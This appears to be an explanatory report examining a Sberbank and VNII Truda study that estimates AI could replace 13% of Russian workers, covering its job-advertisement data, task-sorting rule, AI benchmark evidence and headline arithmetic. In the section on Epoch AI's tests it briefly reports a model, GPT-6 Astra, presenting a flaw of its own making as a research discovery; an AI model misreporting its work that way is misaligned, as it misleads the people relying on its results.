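# The Sberbank study estimating that AI could replace 13% of Russian workers

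## What the study says and who produced it

*What Work Will AI Take Over?* is a study of how artificial intelligence could change employment in Russia. Its authors work for Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and the All-Russian Research Institute of Labour (VNII Truda). They estimate that AI could affect the jobs of 51% of employed Russians, according to the business daily Kommersant's *AI Will Save on Wages* (2026). AI could completely take over the work of 13%, in occupations the study calls "replaceable", such as shop assistants, accountants and executive assistants. Another 38%, including managers, engineers, teachers and doctors, are in a group the study calls "augmented" and would have to reorganise their work to do it with AI. AI would not affect the remaining 49%, who mostly do physical work, such as drivers, security guards and labourers. The authors also calculate that AI could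 free up 27% of what Russian employers pay in wages, or about 25 trillion rubles a year, according to the news site Meduza's *AI could replace 13% of Russian workers, according to Sberbank study* (2026).

Sber publishes many forecasts about AI and work, so this report calls this one the job-task study. It uses 19 million job advertisements to list the tasks that make up Russian occupations, and sorts those tasks by what AI could do with them.

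### Publication and authors

Kommersant published its article online at 1 a.m. on 27 November 2026. Meduza, an independent Russian outlet that works from exile, published an English version by early afternoon, citing Kommersant. A Meduza journalist wrote the piece in Russian, an AI model translated it, and an editor checked the translation. English readers therefore get the numbers at third hand, but the figures that appear in both articles match.

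No public copy of the study had come to light by early December 2026, and Meduza links to Kommersant's article rather than to the study itself. Outsiders therefore know only what journalists chose to report. This makes the estimate hard to assess, because it depends on choices that a newspaper has little room to explain, such as how much of a job AI must be able to do before the whole job counts as replaceable.

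The bank's authors come from the Centre for Macroeconomic Research, part of Sber's environmental, social and governance (ESG) directorate. In August 2026 the Centre had already presented a study of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, which reported that demand for skills in using it had grown fivefold in two years, according to the technology site CNews' *AI Is Changing the Labour Market* (2026). The head of the Centre, Alexander Isakov, said in June 2026 that AI would not raise unemployment in Russia over the long run, as RT's Russian service reported in *AI Will Not Provoke a Long-Term Rise in Unemployment in Russia* (2026). The Centre answers to Sber's management, and Sber answers to the Russian state, which owns just over half of the bank's shares.

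VNII Truda, the Russian Labour Ministry research institute named on the November job-task study, had earlier produced a much lower estimate by a different method. According to www1.ru's *Not a robot from the factory, but an AI from the office* (2026), the institute calculated in the spring that about 7.5% of people employed in Russia's regions might lose their jobs, or see their duties change seriously, in the coming years. Its acting general director, Vladimir Smirnov, said its analysts had surveyed several thousand companies that were already introducing AI. The May figure of 7.5% covers lost and transformed jobs together, while the November study put replaceable and assisted jobs together at 51%. The two figures need not contradict each other, since the first concerns companies' experience in the next few years and the second concerns what AI is technically able to do.

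So both authors ultimately answer to the Russian government. But neither Kommersant nor Meduza presents the 13% figure as an official forecast, and there is no reason to treat it as one.

### Sber as employer and as seller of AI

Most people will call this the Sberbank study, and the bank's position deserves a closer look than the institute's. Sber employs more than 200,000 people, many of them in the kind of office work that the authors think AI can change, so it should save on wages if AI lets any Russian employer do so.

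Sber also builds and sells AI. Its best-known product is GigaChat, a language model offered to the public and to companies. One of its research groups, Sber AI Lab, works on recommendation systems, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) and medical uses, and says its research strongly influences Sber's business and technology strategy. Anna Loevskaya, who runs a Sber department called "Business Assistant", told the banking magazine B.O what companies stand to gain from AI in *With Artificial Intelligence, Doing Business Is More Convenient and Simpler* (2026). She said that 71% of large Russian companies used generative AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, up 17 percentage points in a year but still below the world average of 88%, which leaves room for Sber to sell more AI.

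Sberbank sells AI, so a high estimate of what AI can do suits it. It also builds these systems and has a huge office staff to try them on, so it may know more about them than an outside economist does. Neither fact establishes whether 13% is too high, too low or about right, but together they make it more important to see the full method, so the missing report is a bigger problem.

On the day the job-task study appeared, Sber announced at AI Journey, its annual AI conference, that office workers could hand 57.2% of their total working time to AI, as the business news agency Prime reported in *AI Can Take On 57.2% of Office Workers' Total Working Time* (2026). That figure comes from a separate piece of research, the office-work study. It is a share of office workers' hours, while the 13% is a share of people in the whole workforce, so the two are not high and low estimates of the same thing.

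### Tasks, exposure and replacement

The job-task study treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Kommersant gives the authors' example of a shop assistant, who takes payments, tracks stock, advises customers and puts goods on the shelves. In the authors' scheme, AI could take payments and track stock by itself and would help the assistant advise customers, but it would not help with the shelves. Most jobs are mixed in this way, and a single kind of task makes up more than 90% of the tasks in only about one occupation in ten.

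The authors count shop assistants as replaceable, although by their own sorting somebody still has to fill the shelves. Presumably an occupation gets this label when the tasks AI could do alone weigh heavily enough in it, but the label cannot mean that AI could do everything the worker does. Kommersant's wording, that AI could "fully" replace these workers, is stronger than this example supports.

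Economists use the word "exposure" for the degree to which AI could do or change the tasks of a job, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The job-task study measures exposure on a scale from 0 to 1. Finance scores highest, at 0.60, and agriculture lowest, at 0.26. Tasks that AI only speeds up can also raise a job's exposure, so a score of 0.60 is not a forecast that 60% of finance workers will lose their jobs.

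Rostislav Kapeliushnikov, an economist at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, also scored detailed occupations by their risk from AI in *Risks of Introducing Artificial Intelligence for Employment in Russia* (2026). Many more jobs may be exposed to AI than replaced by it. HSE researchers judged almost a third of Russian jobs to be at risk of some influence from AI, but the threat of full automation to be negligible, the newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Almost a Third of Jobs in Russia Face the Risk of AI Influence* (2026). Three days after the job-task study appeared, the Labour Ministry said that about a quarter of world employment is in occupations where generative AI can change how people do some of their tasks. That figure, reported in Vedomosti's *Labour Ministry: A Quarter of World Employment Is in Occupations Where AI Is Being Introduced* (2026), also measures exposure,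 though it could easily be mistaken for a count of threatened jobs.

AI can do an automatable task without a person, while in an assisted task a person still makes the decisions but works faster. The 38% in the assisted group are not necessarily safe from job losses. If AI makes ten engineers 25% more productive, eight can do the work that ten did before. Unless there is more engineering to be done, the employer can manage with two fewer, even though all ten count as assisted. The authors' estimated wage saving rests partly on this effect, since they expect some of it to come from managers who get more done.

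The 13% of workers counted as replaceable will not necessarily lose their jobs. For a replaceable job to disappear, somebody has to build a product that does its tasks reliably, and the employer has to find that product cheaper than the worker. The firm then has to reassign the leftover tasks, such as stocking shelves in a shop. Even then, it may dismiss nobody, because it can leave the post empty when its holder retires or move the holder to other work. Meduza's opening line, that AI "will let Russian businesses cut some office and retail workers", is closer to a prediction of layoffs than Kommersant's, which is about AI reducing the need for such staff.

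Isakov, who heads the research centre behind the 13% estimate, says AI will not raise unemployment in the long run. This does not contradict the study, because being able to do people's work does not mean AI will leave them unemployed. Sber as a whole takes a similar view. The news agency SIA.RU, in *+1.4% to GDP* (2026), described the bank in November as believing in a "soft" scenario for AI and the Russian labour market.

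In the press accounts, the authors give no date for the 13%. The closest the coverage comes to a timetable is Kommersant's mention of a "baseline scenario" in connection with the wage saving. The number might describe what AI can already do in 2026 or what the authors expect it to do in 2035, which is an enormous difference given how fast the technology is moving. Without a deadline, the forecast also can't be proved wrong. Until the authors supply one, it is safer to read the 13% as a description of what Russian jobs consist of, which leaves open what will happen to the people who hold them.

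The three groups in the study add up to 73.6 million people, roughly everyone employed in Russia. Rosstat, the state statistics agency, put unemployment at 2.2% in September 2026, or 1.7 million people aged 15 and over, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva's report *Rosstat: Unemployment in the Country Was 2.2% in September*. *Unemployment in Russia Turned Out to Be the Lowest Among the World's Largest Economies*, published by Moscow 24 on 3 December 2026, gave the same figure. The replaceable group, at 9.4 million, is more than five times the number of unemployed people in Russia, where employers are short of workers.

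## How job advertisements became a list of tasks

The job-task study needed a list of what people do in each Russian job before it could assess what AI might do there. The researchers built their own list from the 19 million job advertisements. According to Kommersant, these covered 436 occupations, and the researchers reduced them to 45,500 typical tasks. The rest of the estimate depends on this list, since a duty missing from it cannot count for or against a job being replaceable.

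That averages roughly 44,000 advertisements and 100 tasks per occupation, though the real spread must be very uneven. The 436 occupations are almost certainly groups in a statistical classification, each covering many job titles. The International Labour Organization's classification, which Russia's official one follows, has exactly 436 groups at its most detailed level. The study's replaceable, assisted and out-of-reach occupations add up to only 433. The international classification has three groups for the armed forces, which the authors may have left out, but Kommersant does not explain the gap.

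### The American model

The authors modelled their list on O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database funded by the US Department of Labor. It replaced a government handbook of job titles in the late 1990s and now describes about 900 occupations, with some 19,000 task statements. Most of the information on tasks comes from workers. Survey staff pick workplaces at random, pick workers there in the right occupation, and send them questionnaires. Each worker marks which tasks on a list belong to the job, rates how important each one is, and says how often they do it, from once a year or less to hourly or more. Workers can also add tasks that the list lacks. For occupations too small or scattered to survey this way, O*NET asks experts. The database also records the skills, knowledge and abilities that each occupation needs, and the conditions people work in.

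Kommersant calls the Russian list an "analogue" of O*NET. That is fair as a description of the format, but O*NET mostly asks people who do a job, while the Russian list summarises what employers write in job advertisements. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the Russian list has ratings of importance or frequency. It also has about 100 tasks per occupation, against about 20 in O*NET, which could mean that it is more detailed or that the authors left in many near-duplicates.

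Kommersant does not say why the study didn't use O*NET, as many researchers outside the United States do, or the International Labour Organization's task list. One likely reason is that American task descriptions don't fit Russian jobs perfectly. *VNII Truda's Analytical System for Monitoring the Public Market of Vacancies and CVs*, an undated slide deck by Vladimir Dzhuma, who runs the institute's data analysis centre, lists the phrases that employers use most in advertisements for personnel staff. They include knowledge of Russia's Labour Code and of 1C ZUP, a Russian payroll program, neither of which would appear in an American survey.

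Russia has its own occupational handbooks. The oldest dates from Soviet times and describes manual jobs by pay grade, and since the 2010s the Labour Ministry has approved newer "professional standards" for many occupations. But experts write these documents to specify what workers should be able to do, so they are a poor guide to how workers actually spend their time.

Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sber's management board, said in June 2026 that a country without a task-based map of its labour market "manages change blindly". Smotrova (2026), in *AI Already Affects More Than 60% of Skills in the Russian Labour Market*, also quotes him as saying that Sber had built the first national skills database drawn from the real market, using "empirical observations" rather than synthetic data. Job advertisements are empirical observations, but they show only what employers asked for.

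### What the authors have not published

No published account gives the job sites or years that the 19 million vacancies came from. Kommersant's main article and its shorter news item on the study both omit this. Earlier work by the same organisations offers some clues.

Vedyakhin's remarks in June concerned a study by Sber and the Labour Ministry that looks like a forerunner of the job-task study. The researchers used AI to analyse 22 million vacancies posted on job sites between 2022 and 2026, and sorted 13,500 skills into 435 occupational groups, according to Pravda Severa's *Artificial Intelligence Changes the Skills Within a Profession, Not the Profession Itself* (2026). In August, Sber's Centre for Macroeconomic Research presented an analysis of 40 million vacancies. Within six months, the bank had reported on 22 million, 40 million and then 19 million vacancies. The August research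 goes back to 2021, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody has explained why the November total is the smallest. The researchers may have removed more duplicates, dropped advertisements too short to list any duties, or used fewer sites.

VNII Truda could also have supplied the data. Dzhuma's slides describe a database that draws on the commercial job sites HeadHunter and SuperJob and the state portal Rabota Rossii. It collected more than 23 million new advertisements in 2020–2021, which the institute estimated was over 80% of the market. The institute has used its monitoring database for similar work before, to update a register of what employers require in 100 standard positions (VNII Truda, 2023, *Analytical and Public Information on the State of the Labour Market*). It would be a natural source for the job-task study, but neither organisation has said that the authors used it.

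The rule for removing duplicates is also unpublished. In VNII Truda's own database, two advertisements count as duplicates only if they match in region, day of publication, title, description, required qualifications and place of work. A vacancy that a shop reposts a week later is therefore counted twice, and so is one that an employer rewords slightly for another site. If the job-task study used a similar rule, its 19 million advertisements represent considerably fewer openings.

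The authors then had to decide when two differently worded duties are the same task. Dzhuma's team found 406,187 variants of the job title "sales cashier" alone, and the wording of duties varies at least as much. Common phrases in advertisements for personnel staff include "selecting staff", "conducting interviews", "conducting telephone interviews" and "mass recruitment". These could be four tasks or one, and the choice affects the result if the authors simply count tasks.

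Nobody can read 19 million advertisements, so a program must have done most of the extraction. It was probably a language model, since Sber makes one and used AI on the June data, but the press accounts do not mention one. A language model asked to list the duties in a vague advertisement may add duties that are typical of the job but not in the text. The usual check is to have people list the duties in a sample by hand and compare the results, but Sber has published no such comparison.

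### Where advertisements mislead

The best-known problem with vacancy data is that they overstate the number of workers in jobs with high staff turnover. Suppose a town has 1,000 shop assistants who stay in a job for a year on average and 1,000 accountants who stay for ten. Employers will advertise for about 1,000 shop assistants a year but only 100 accountants. Anyone who counted advertisements would think the town had ten times as many shop assistants as accountants.

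This probably distorts the 13% less than one might expect. Since the three groups cover roughly the whole workforce, the authors must have taken the number of people in each occupation from employment figures and used advertisements only to find out what those people do. But turnover can still distort the list of tasks for an occupation. A large chain that replaces its cashiers every few months posts far more advertisements than a village shop where the same person has worked for twenty years, so it has far more influence on which duties count as typical for a shop assistant.

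Many jobs never appear on a job site. Informal employers, such as small building crews and market traders, tend to hire through acquaintances, and self-employed people do not advertise their own jobs. Schools and hospitals often recruit directly from colleges or through personal contacts, and their advertisements may include little detail about the work because everyone knows what a teacher does. Teachers and doctors are among the study's main examples of assisted occupations, so thin descriptions of their work leave the study with less to sort.

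The choice of job site also matters. Labour Minister Anton Kotyakov said in July 2026 that 46% of the roughly 1.9 million vacancies on the state portal were for manual workers, as Ignatova (2026) reported in *Anton Kotyakov: About 3 Million Workers and Specialists Need to Be Brought into the Economy*. Sber's August research, whose sites are also unknown, listed sales managers, accountants and call-centre operators among the most common vacancies. An occupation advertised on both kinds of site, such as warehouse worker, may have different duties on each.

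Advertisements also contain a lot that has nothing to do with tasks. Dzhuma's slides list "no experience", "from home" and "wish to develop in the field" among the phrases that distinguish advertisements for junior personnel staff. Vaccarino and Pelucchi (2021), in *The Role of AI in the Data Collection and Analysis System*, a training course on labour-market data, list detecting such noise as one of the main jobs of any system that turns online vacancies into statistics. Removing the noise cannot restore the tasks that employers left out. Employers don't need to say that a driver has to watch the road, and they have reason to mention the interesting duties and leave out the dull ones.

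### Counting tasks and counting hours

Job advertisements list duties but rarely say how many hours a week each one takes, which is the most important omission for a claim about replacing workers. Kommersant mentions no weighting by hours, and its figure for how few occupations consist almost entirely of one kind of task appears to be a simple count. The researchers could have taken hours from another source, but no account mentions one.

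The study's shop assistant example shows how much this can change. The tasks and their classes below come from the study, but the hours are invented.

| Task | Class | Hours a week, small clothes shop | Hours a week, supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking payments | AI alone | 8 | 24 |
| Tracking stock | AI alone | 4 | 2 |
| Advising customers | Person with AI | 12 | 2 |
| Stocking shelves | Physical | 16 | 12 |
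| Total | | 40 | 40 |

Two of the four tasks are automatable, so by count the job is 50% automatable in both shops. By hours, it is 30% automatable in the clothes shop (12 of 40 hours) and 65% in the supermarket (26 of 40). If a job counted as replaceable once half of it was automatable (also an invented threshold), both jobs would exactly meet the threshold by count, but only the supermarket job would meet it by hours.

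A count also depends on how finely the work is divided. Suppose the program that reads the advertisements splits stocking shelves into unloading deliveries, arranging goods and changing price tags. The job now has six tasks, of which AI can do two on its own, so its automatable share falls from 50% to 33%. The work itself hasn't changed, so the shares by hours stay at 30% and 65%. The Russian list has about 100 tasks per occupation, so there are many places where splitting tasks differently could change the result.

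Weighting by hours could therefore raise or lower the 13%. Office advertisements tend to list many small duties, which could inflate the automatable share of a job if most of those duties take minutes. But a cashier's one automatable task may fill most of the day. The authors could have weighted each task by the share of advertisements that mention it, so that rare duties didn't count as much as common ones. However, employers may often mention a duty that takes little time. O*NET's frequency ratings have a similar weakness, because a task that comes up every hour may take only two minutes each time. Measuring the hours would require asking workers how they spend their time, or watching them.

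### What advertisements do better than a handbook

Vacancies are still worth using because employers rewrite their advertisements whenever they need something new, while a handbook changes when a committee revises it. By November 2026, according to Prime, Sber had already counted 4,700 vacancies from September that asked for generative-AI skills. Sber's August research found employers looking for prompt engineers and developers of AI agents, jobs that older handbooks could not have included.

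Many advertisements also state a wage, so economists can work out what a particular skill is worth. In VNII Truda's data for 2021, employers who required a certain welding certificate offered an average of 123,658 rubles a month, while those who did not offered 65,826. Advertisements usually name the employer too, so researchers can follow individual companies, which they cannot do with a list of typical occupations.

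Skorobogatov and Sviridov (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Structure and Content of Vacancies in the Russian Labour Market*, an HSE study, used 3.5 million HeadHunter vacancies from about 35,000 firms, published up to spring 2022, to examine whether firms with more tasks that AI could do also employed more people. These firms had more AI staff, which Skorobogatov and Sviridov interpret as a sign of AI replacing other labour, but the firms also had more staff in other jobs and more employees overall. These associations do not show that AI caused the extra hiring, and the data stop before ChatGPT came out. Still, the abstract alone gives the job site, the number of firms and the end date, which is more than anyone has published about the 19 million vacancies in the job-task study.

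Sber's August research used advertisements to follow change over time. The share of vacancies with a high level of automation fell from 30.5% to 24.1%, while the share in which AI could do a lot to assist a person rose from 18.0% to 23.6%, according to V Gorode N's *AI Is Changing the Labour Market* (2026). Isakov, whose centre did the research, said the first share had fallen by a sixth since 2021, although the published figures show a drop of about a fifth. He sees this as a sign that AI is already changing whom employers look for. He may be right, but the turnover problem applies in full here because the research counts advertisements, not workers. If shop assistants and call-centre operators had started staying longer in their jobs, employers would have posted fewer of these vacancies, and the share would have fallen even if AI had had no effect.

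## How tasks were sorted, and whether the rule fits present AI

The job-task study sorted 45,500 tasks into three classes. It classes tasks that follow set procedures as automatable, meaning that AI can do them without a person. Tasks that require decisions are classed as assisted, and physical actions as unchanged. Kommersant describes this rule in only a few lines. The rest of the estimate follows from the rule, including which whole occupations count as replaceable.

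The rule sorts tasks by the kind of work involved, regardless of what AI systems can currently do. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by contrast, Eloundou and colleagues had people and a language model judge whether such models could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes, with no loss of quality. Those judgments change as models improve, but whether a task follows a set procedure does not, so the Russian authors would have sorted most of their tasks the same way in 2016. Their rule works only if the limits of AI happen to match the divisions between these three kinds of work.

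Nobody has published who or what did the sorting. One person spending a minute on each task would need about 19 working weeks, so a small team could have done it, but a language model seems more likely. It is easy to find tasks that are hard to classify. An accountant who "processes invoices" can usually follow a procedure, but a bill for building work could be for either a repair or an improvement, and the accountant has to decide which because it affects how the company must record it. A job advertisement will use the same phrase for the routine work and the judgment, and whoever sorts the phrase has to put it in one class.

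### The shop assistant's four tasks

The authors' example of taking payments raises similar difficulties. They count this task as automatable, and most of it does follow a fixed sequence. But self-service tills have done it for years without AI, largely by having customers scan their own shopping. Scanning is also physical work, so the authors could have put part of the task in the third class. Shops still need an employee to step in when a barcode won't scan, a customer wants a refund or someone buying beer looks underage, though one person can watch several tills, which saves a lot of labour.

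The other task the study counts as automatable is tracking stock. AI can read a delivery note and update the records, but it can't account for broken bottles in the crate unless somebody reports them or points a camera at them.

The study classes advising customers as assisted, presumably because the shop assistant has to judge what each customer needs. Yet a chatbot can already explain which of two drills will go through concrete, and people who shop online mostly manage without an assistant. If shop assistants keep this task, it may be because customers like talking to a person. Filling the shelves is manual work, so it is the easiest of the four tasks to sort.

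Rustam Ainetdinov directs School 21, a programming school that Sber founded. He expects digital technology to take over some tasks in mass occupations without abolishing the occupations, according to Lenta.ru's *The Consequences of Introducing AI for Retail Employees* (2026). His view fits how the authors sorted these four tasks better than it fits their decision to call shop assistants replaceable.

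### Routine and non-routine work

Economists have long used this rule. Autor, Levy and Murnane argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace people in routine tasks, which workers do by following explicit rules. They argued that computers make workers more productive in non-routine mental work, such as solving problems or persuading people. Gimpelson and Kapeliushnikov applied the distinction to detailed categories of Russian occupations in *Routineness and the Risks of Automation in the Russian Labour Market* (2022), treating each occupation as a mixture of routine and non-routine tasks.

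The table compares the 2003 scheme with the rule in the job-task study.

| Task | Autor, Levy and Murnane | Job-task study |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Routine: computers replace people | AI alone |
| Diagnosing a patient | Non-routine: computers help people | Person with AI |
| Repetitive assembly | Routine: machines replace people | Unchanged |
| Driving a lorry | Non-routine: computers change little | Unchanged |

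The two schemes are 23 years apart but agree on everything except assembly-line work. They differ there because the Russian study covers only what AI will change.

The older scheme reasonably linked automation with routine, because programmers had to write down every step, and people cannot write down how they recognise a face or compose a persuasive letter. Generative AI learns from examples, so nobody has to spell out the steps. A language model may now write a passable press release more easily than it can process a refund in a badly designed accounting program, even though only the refund follows a set procedure.

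The Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre in Moscow, found that about 50 Russian occupations are under pressure from both traditional automation and AI. Its summary lists translators, journalists, designers, marketers, application programmers and public relations specialists among them. Few people in these jobs spend most of their day following set procedures.

More recent research focuses less on whether work is routine and more on how much its decisions matter. Japan's Cabinet Office (2024), in *AI Complementing and Replacing Labour, by Worker Characteristics*, drew on work at the International Monetary Fund by Cazzaniga and colleagues. It concluded that AI was likely to help people in jobs where decisions matter a great deal, and might replace most clerical support workers. This is close to the job-task study's rule. But the Cabinet Office warned that its findings could change,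 because AI was advancing quickly and would probably be able to do more tasks in future.

### Set procedures

Lenta.ru's *Gref Named the Functions That Remain with People in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, said in September 2026 that AI could in time completely replace all mathematical logic that people can turn into an algorithm. This is much the same idea as the study's first class of tasks, but Gref usefully specifies that he is talking about what AI could do eventually.

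Recent tests give this part of the rule a good deal of support. The analyst firm Signal65 gave Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the American company Anthropic, 280 jobs of the kind companies give to AI agents. The model completed 276 of them entirely correctly, a failure rate of 1.4%. When the documents it had did not contain the answer to a question, it invented one 0.7% of the time, compared with 7.6% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5. A 1.4% failure rate is low, but a company that processes 10,000 invoices a month at that rate would get about 140 wrong. Someone would have to find those errors, unless the company decided to accept them, as it already accepts its staff's mistakes.

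Models do worse when they have to operate ordinary software on a screen. OpenAI reported at the release of GPT-6 Astra that the model can fill in online forms and update customer records. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Office procedures often involve several old programs, so this weakness matters for the tasks that the Sberbank study rates as easiest to automate.

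Decades of conventional software have not automated the office work that still needs people. If a clerk in 2026 still copies figures from one system to another, it is probably because the documents arrive as bad scans or the two systems don't work together. Language models handle such problems far better than older programs did, so they may take over this work. But a task isn't necessarily easy to automate just because someone once wrote a procedure for it.

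Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in Russia, so Russian employers would have to rely mainly on domestic models such as GigaChat, or on models that anyone can download. Signal65's baseline, the downloadable model Gemma-4-31B, made about eight times as many errors as Fable 5.1 after weighting. Better downloadable models exist, and Russian companies will presumably get today's best performance months or years late.

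Epoch AI, an American research group, has set a stricter test by giving models work that its own staff do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work they produced. In one research task, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and Astra then reported this as a discovery about the models.

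Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task.

These failures are weaker evidence against the Sberbank study's first class than they seem, because planning research and designing graphics take a lot of judgement. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work, which is roughly how the study divided tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

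The study is mostly right about which tasks AI does best, but "without a person" is too strong for Russian workplaces in 2026. This class probably overstates what AI can do alone today, mainly because people still have to handle exceptions and check the output. The gap is shrinking quickly and could be small by 2030.

### Decisions

Diagnosis is one of the clearest examples of a decision, and doctors are among the Sberbank study's main examples of assisted workers. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. It simulates a panel of clinical experts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The system chooses what to ask about the patient's history and which tests to order, then revises its hypotheses as results come in.

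The researchers used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system got 83% of them right, according to *"Better Than a Doctor"* (Park, 2026). General physicians got 36% right when they could use textbooks and search the internet, and 22% when they could not. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The comparison somewhat favors the system, because hospitals normally give such hard cases to specialists or teams of doctors. *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases* (Sizov, 2026) points out that none took part. The test was also a simulation that did not establish what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). In a hospital, somebody has to examine the patient before there are findings to reason about.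 Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should be more informative.

Still, these results make it hard to defend the rule on grounds of ability. The reported figures compare the system alone with doctors alone, while the authors expect doctors and AI to work together. To improve on the system's diagnoses, a doctor would have to spot the 17% of hard cases it gets wrong without overruling it too often in the other 83%. That would be difficult for someone who gets 36% right even with textbooks and an internet search. Sizov also notes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's own software added to it. Other developers can therefore expect similar gains as general-purpose models get better.

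At the end of 2025, Sber issued a corporate loan that an AI agent had approved without any human involvement, according to NewsProm.ru's *Sber: In the Near Future AI Will Not Replace People* (2026). The bank planned to handle up to half of its deals with medium-sized and large businesses this way in 2026. Approving a loan seems to be a decision, so under the study's rule a person should be involved.

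The authors could argue that this is a set procedure because the agent follows the bank's credit policy, but that would make the class of a task depend on how thoroughly an employer has written down its policies. Many decisions could then become automatable without any change in the work. Sber sells a platform for this, GigaCowork, where companies describe how a process should run in terms of their own business rules and AI agents carry out the routine steps.

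Creative work is still some way from this point. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which the center built with the company Scale to measure how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or video animation, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent managed only 2.5% of projects when the index came out, according to Human Progress, a website that reprinted part of the announcement. The newest models complete substantially more. AI has progressed faster in translation. It wrote the whole first draft of Meduza's English translation of its article on the job-task study, but an editor checked the draft, so the work counts as assisted under the study's rule.

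The stronger defence of the rule is that people may stay in charge even where AI makes better decisions. Someone has to answer for a wrong diagnosis or a bad loan, and Russian health law assigns diagnosis to the attending physician. Russia's personal data law also restricts decisions made solely by automated processing if they have legal consequences for individuals, unless the person has consented in writing or another law allows it. Patients and parents may insist on a human doctor or teacher however well AI scores on tests. Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin describes a version of this called "controlled autonomy", in which AI agents do the routine work and people make the strategic and expensive decisions after an agent prepares the case.

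The argument that a person must answer for the work is a serious one, and it will probably hold for many doctors and teachers for years. But the Sberbank study would have to apply it evenly. Someone also has to answer for a company's accounts, yet the study counts accountants as replaceable. The need for a responsible person also doesn't determine how many people an employer needs. One doctor could sign off diagnoses for far more patients than he or she could examine alone, much as one employee now oversees a row of self-checkout tills.

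The rule therefore underestimates what AI could do alone. AI could already do some of the tasks in the assisted class without a person, and that number will grow. The rule looks like a much better guide to what employers will let AI do, at least where mistakes are expensive and a particular person has to answer for them.

### Physical work

The Sberbank study's third class combines very different tasks. Stacking shelves and laying bricks require a machine that can handle objects skilfully, which is expensive and still rare outside factories. In driving, the car or lorry is already the machine, and the driver mainly watches the road and decides what to do. Under the study's own rule, a task full of decisions belongs in the assisted class, but the study counts drivers among the workers outside AI's reach.

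Driverless taxis show that it is a mistake to class driving as a task that AI leaves unchanged, even though the taxis still have limits. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. It operates only in areas it has prepared for, and it has done most of its driving where winters are mild. Its cars can request guidance from remote staff when the software has trouble. Waymo has also recalled its software several times, including in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

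Russia is well behind in self-driving vehicles. Self-driving lorries began carrying freight on the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg in 2023, with an engineer in the cab, and the internet company Yandex has tested robotaxis in Moscow. Snow and poor road markings will make progress slower than in Arizona. But Sber founded a self-driving company, SberAutoTech, in 2020, which suggests the bank thought AI could affect drivers.

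Some security guards do physical work, such as patrolling a building, but others watch camera feeds, and software can already flag a person climbing a fence. Whether AI leaves guards' jobs unchanged depends on how many of them spend their shifts in front of screens.

In June 2026, Sber's Vedyakhin said that AI would affect 60–70% of the skills in every occupation, which he said meant two-thirds of what people now do, according to Pravda Severa. That is hard to reconcile with the job-task study, which five months later put 49% of workers in occupations that AI would not affect. Skills and tasks are different things, and "affect" can mean very little. A labourer who uses a phone to translate a foreman's instructions has had a skill affected, even though his manual work is unchanged. Even so, the two statements give very different impressions of how much AI will change a Russian driver's job.

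The authors can fairly answer that they set out to study AI, not robots. Software can reach a million office computers in a week, while someone has to build, deliver and repair each robot. According to Vesti's *Sber on Whether Robots Can Completely Replace People* (2026), Ivan Kalinov, who directs Sber's department of autonomous solutions, told the AI Journey conference that robots were so far creating more jobs at Sber because people had to assemble and service them. This defence is good enough for bricklayers and shelf-stackers for the next few years, but it fails for drivers, because the software that drives the car is AI.

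By treating physical tasks as beyond AI's reach, the study understates how much work AI could replace. The error is small for 2026, when hardly any Russian drivers have lost work to driverless vehicles. It could become the largest error among the three classes if the estimate is meant to cover the 2030s, because the occupations the study puts outside AI's reach employ 36.3 million people, nearly four times as many as the replaceable ones.

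## How the tasks add up to 13% of workers

After sorting the tasks, the Sberbank study put each occupation into one of three groups and added up the workers in each group. Kommersant reports the number of occupations and workers in each group, and the shares and averages in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Group | Occupations | Workers, millions | Share of workers | Average workers per occupation |
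|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable | 39 | 9.4 | 12.8% | 241,000 |
| Assisted | 186 | 27.9 | 37.9% | 150,000 |
| Outside AI's reach | 208 | 36.3 | 49.3% | 175,000 |
| Total | 433 | 73.6 | 100% | 170,000 |

The shares round to the published 13%, 38% and 49%. Three occupations are missing from the total, but including them would raise the 13% by only about 0.6 of a percentage point if they were of average size and all replaceable.

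The arithmetic is fine, then, but it starts from the labels, and the authors have not published the rule they used to assign them.

### The missing rule

The 39 replaceable occupations are almost certainly not the ones in which AI could do more than 90% of the tasks, because they include shop assistants. Their number is close only to the total number of occupations in which any single class makes up more than 90% of the tasks, which is one in ten, or around 43.

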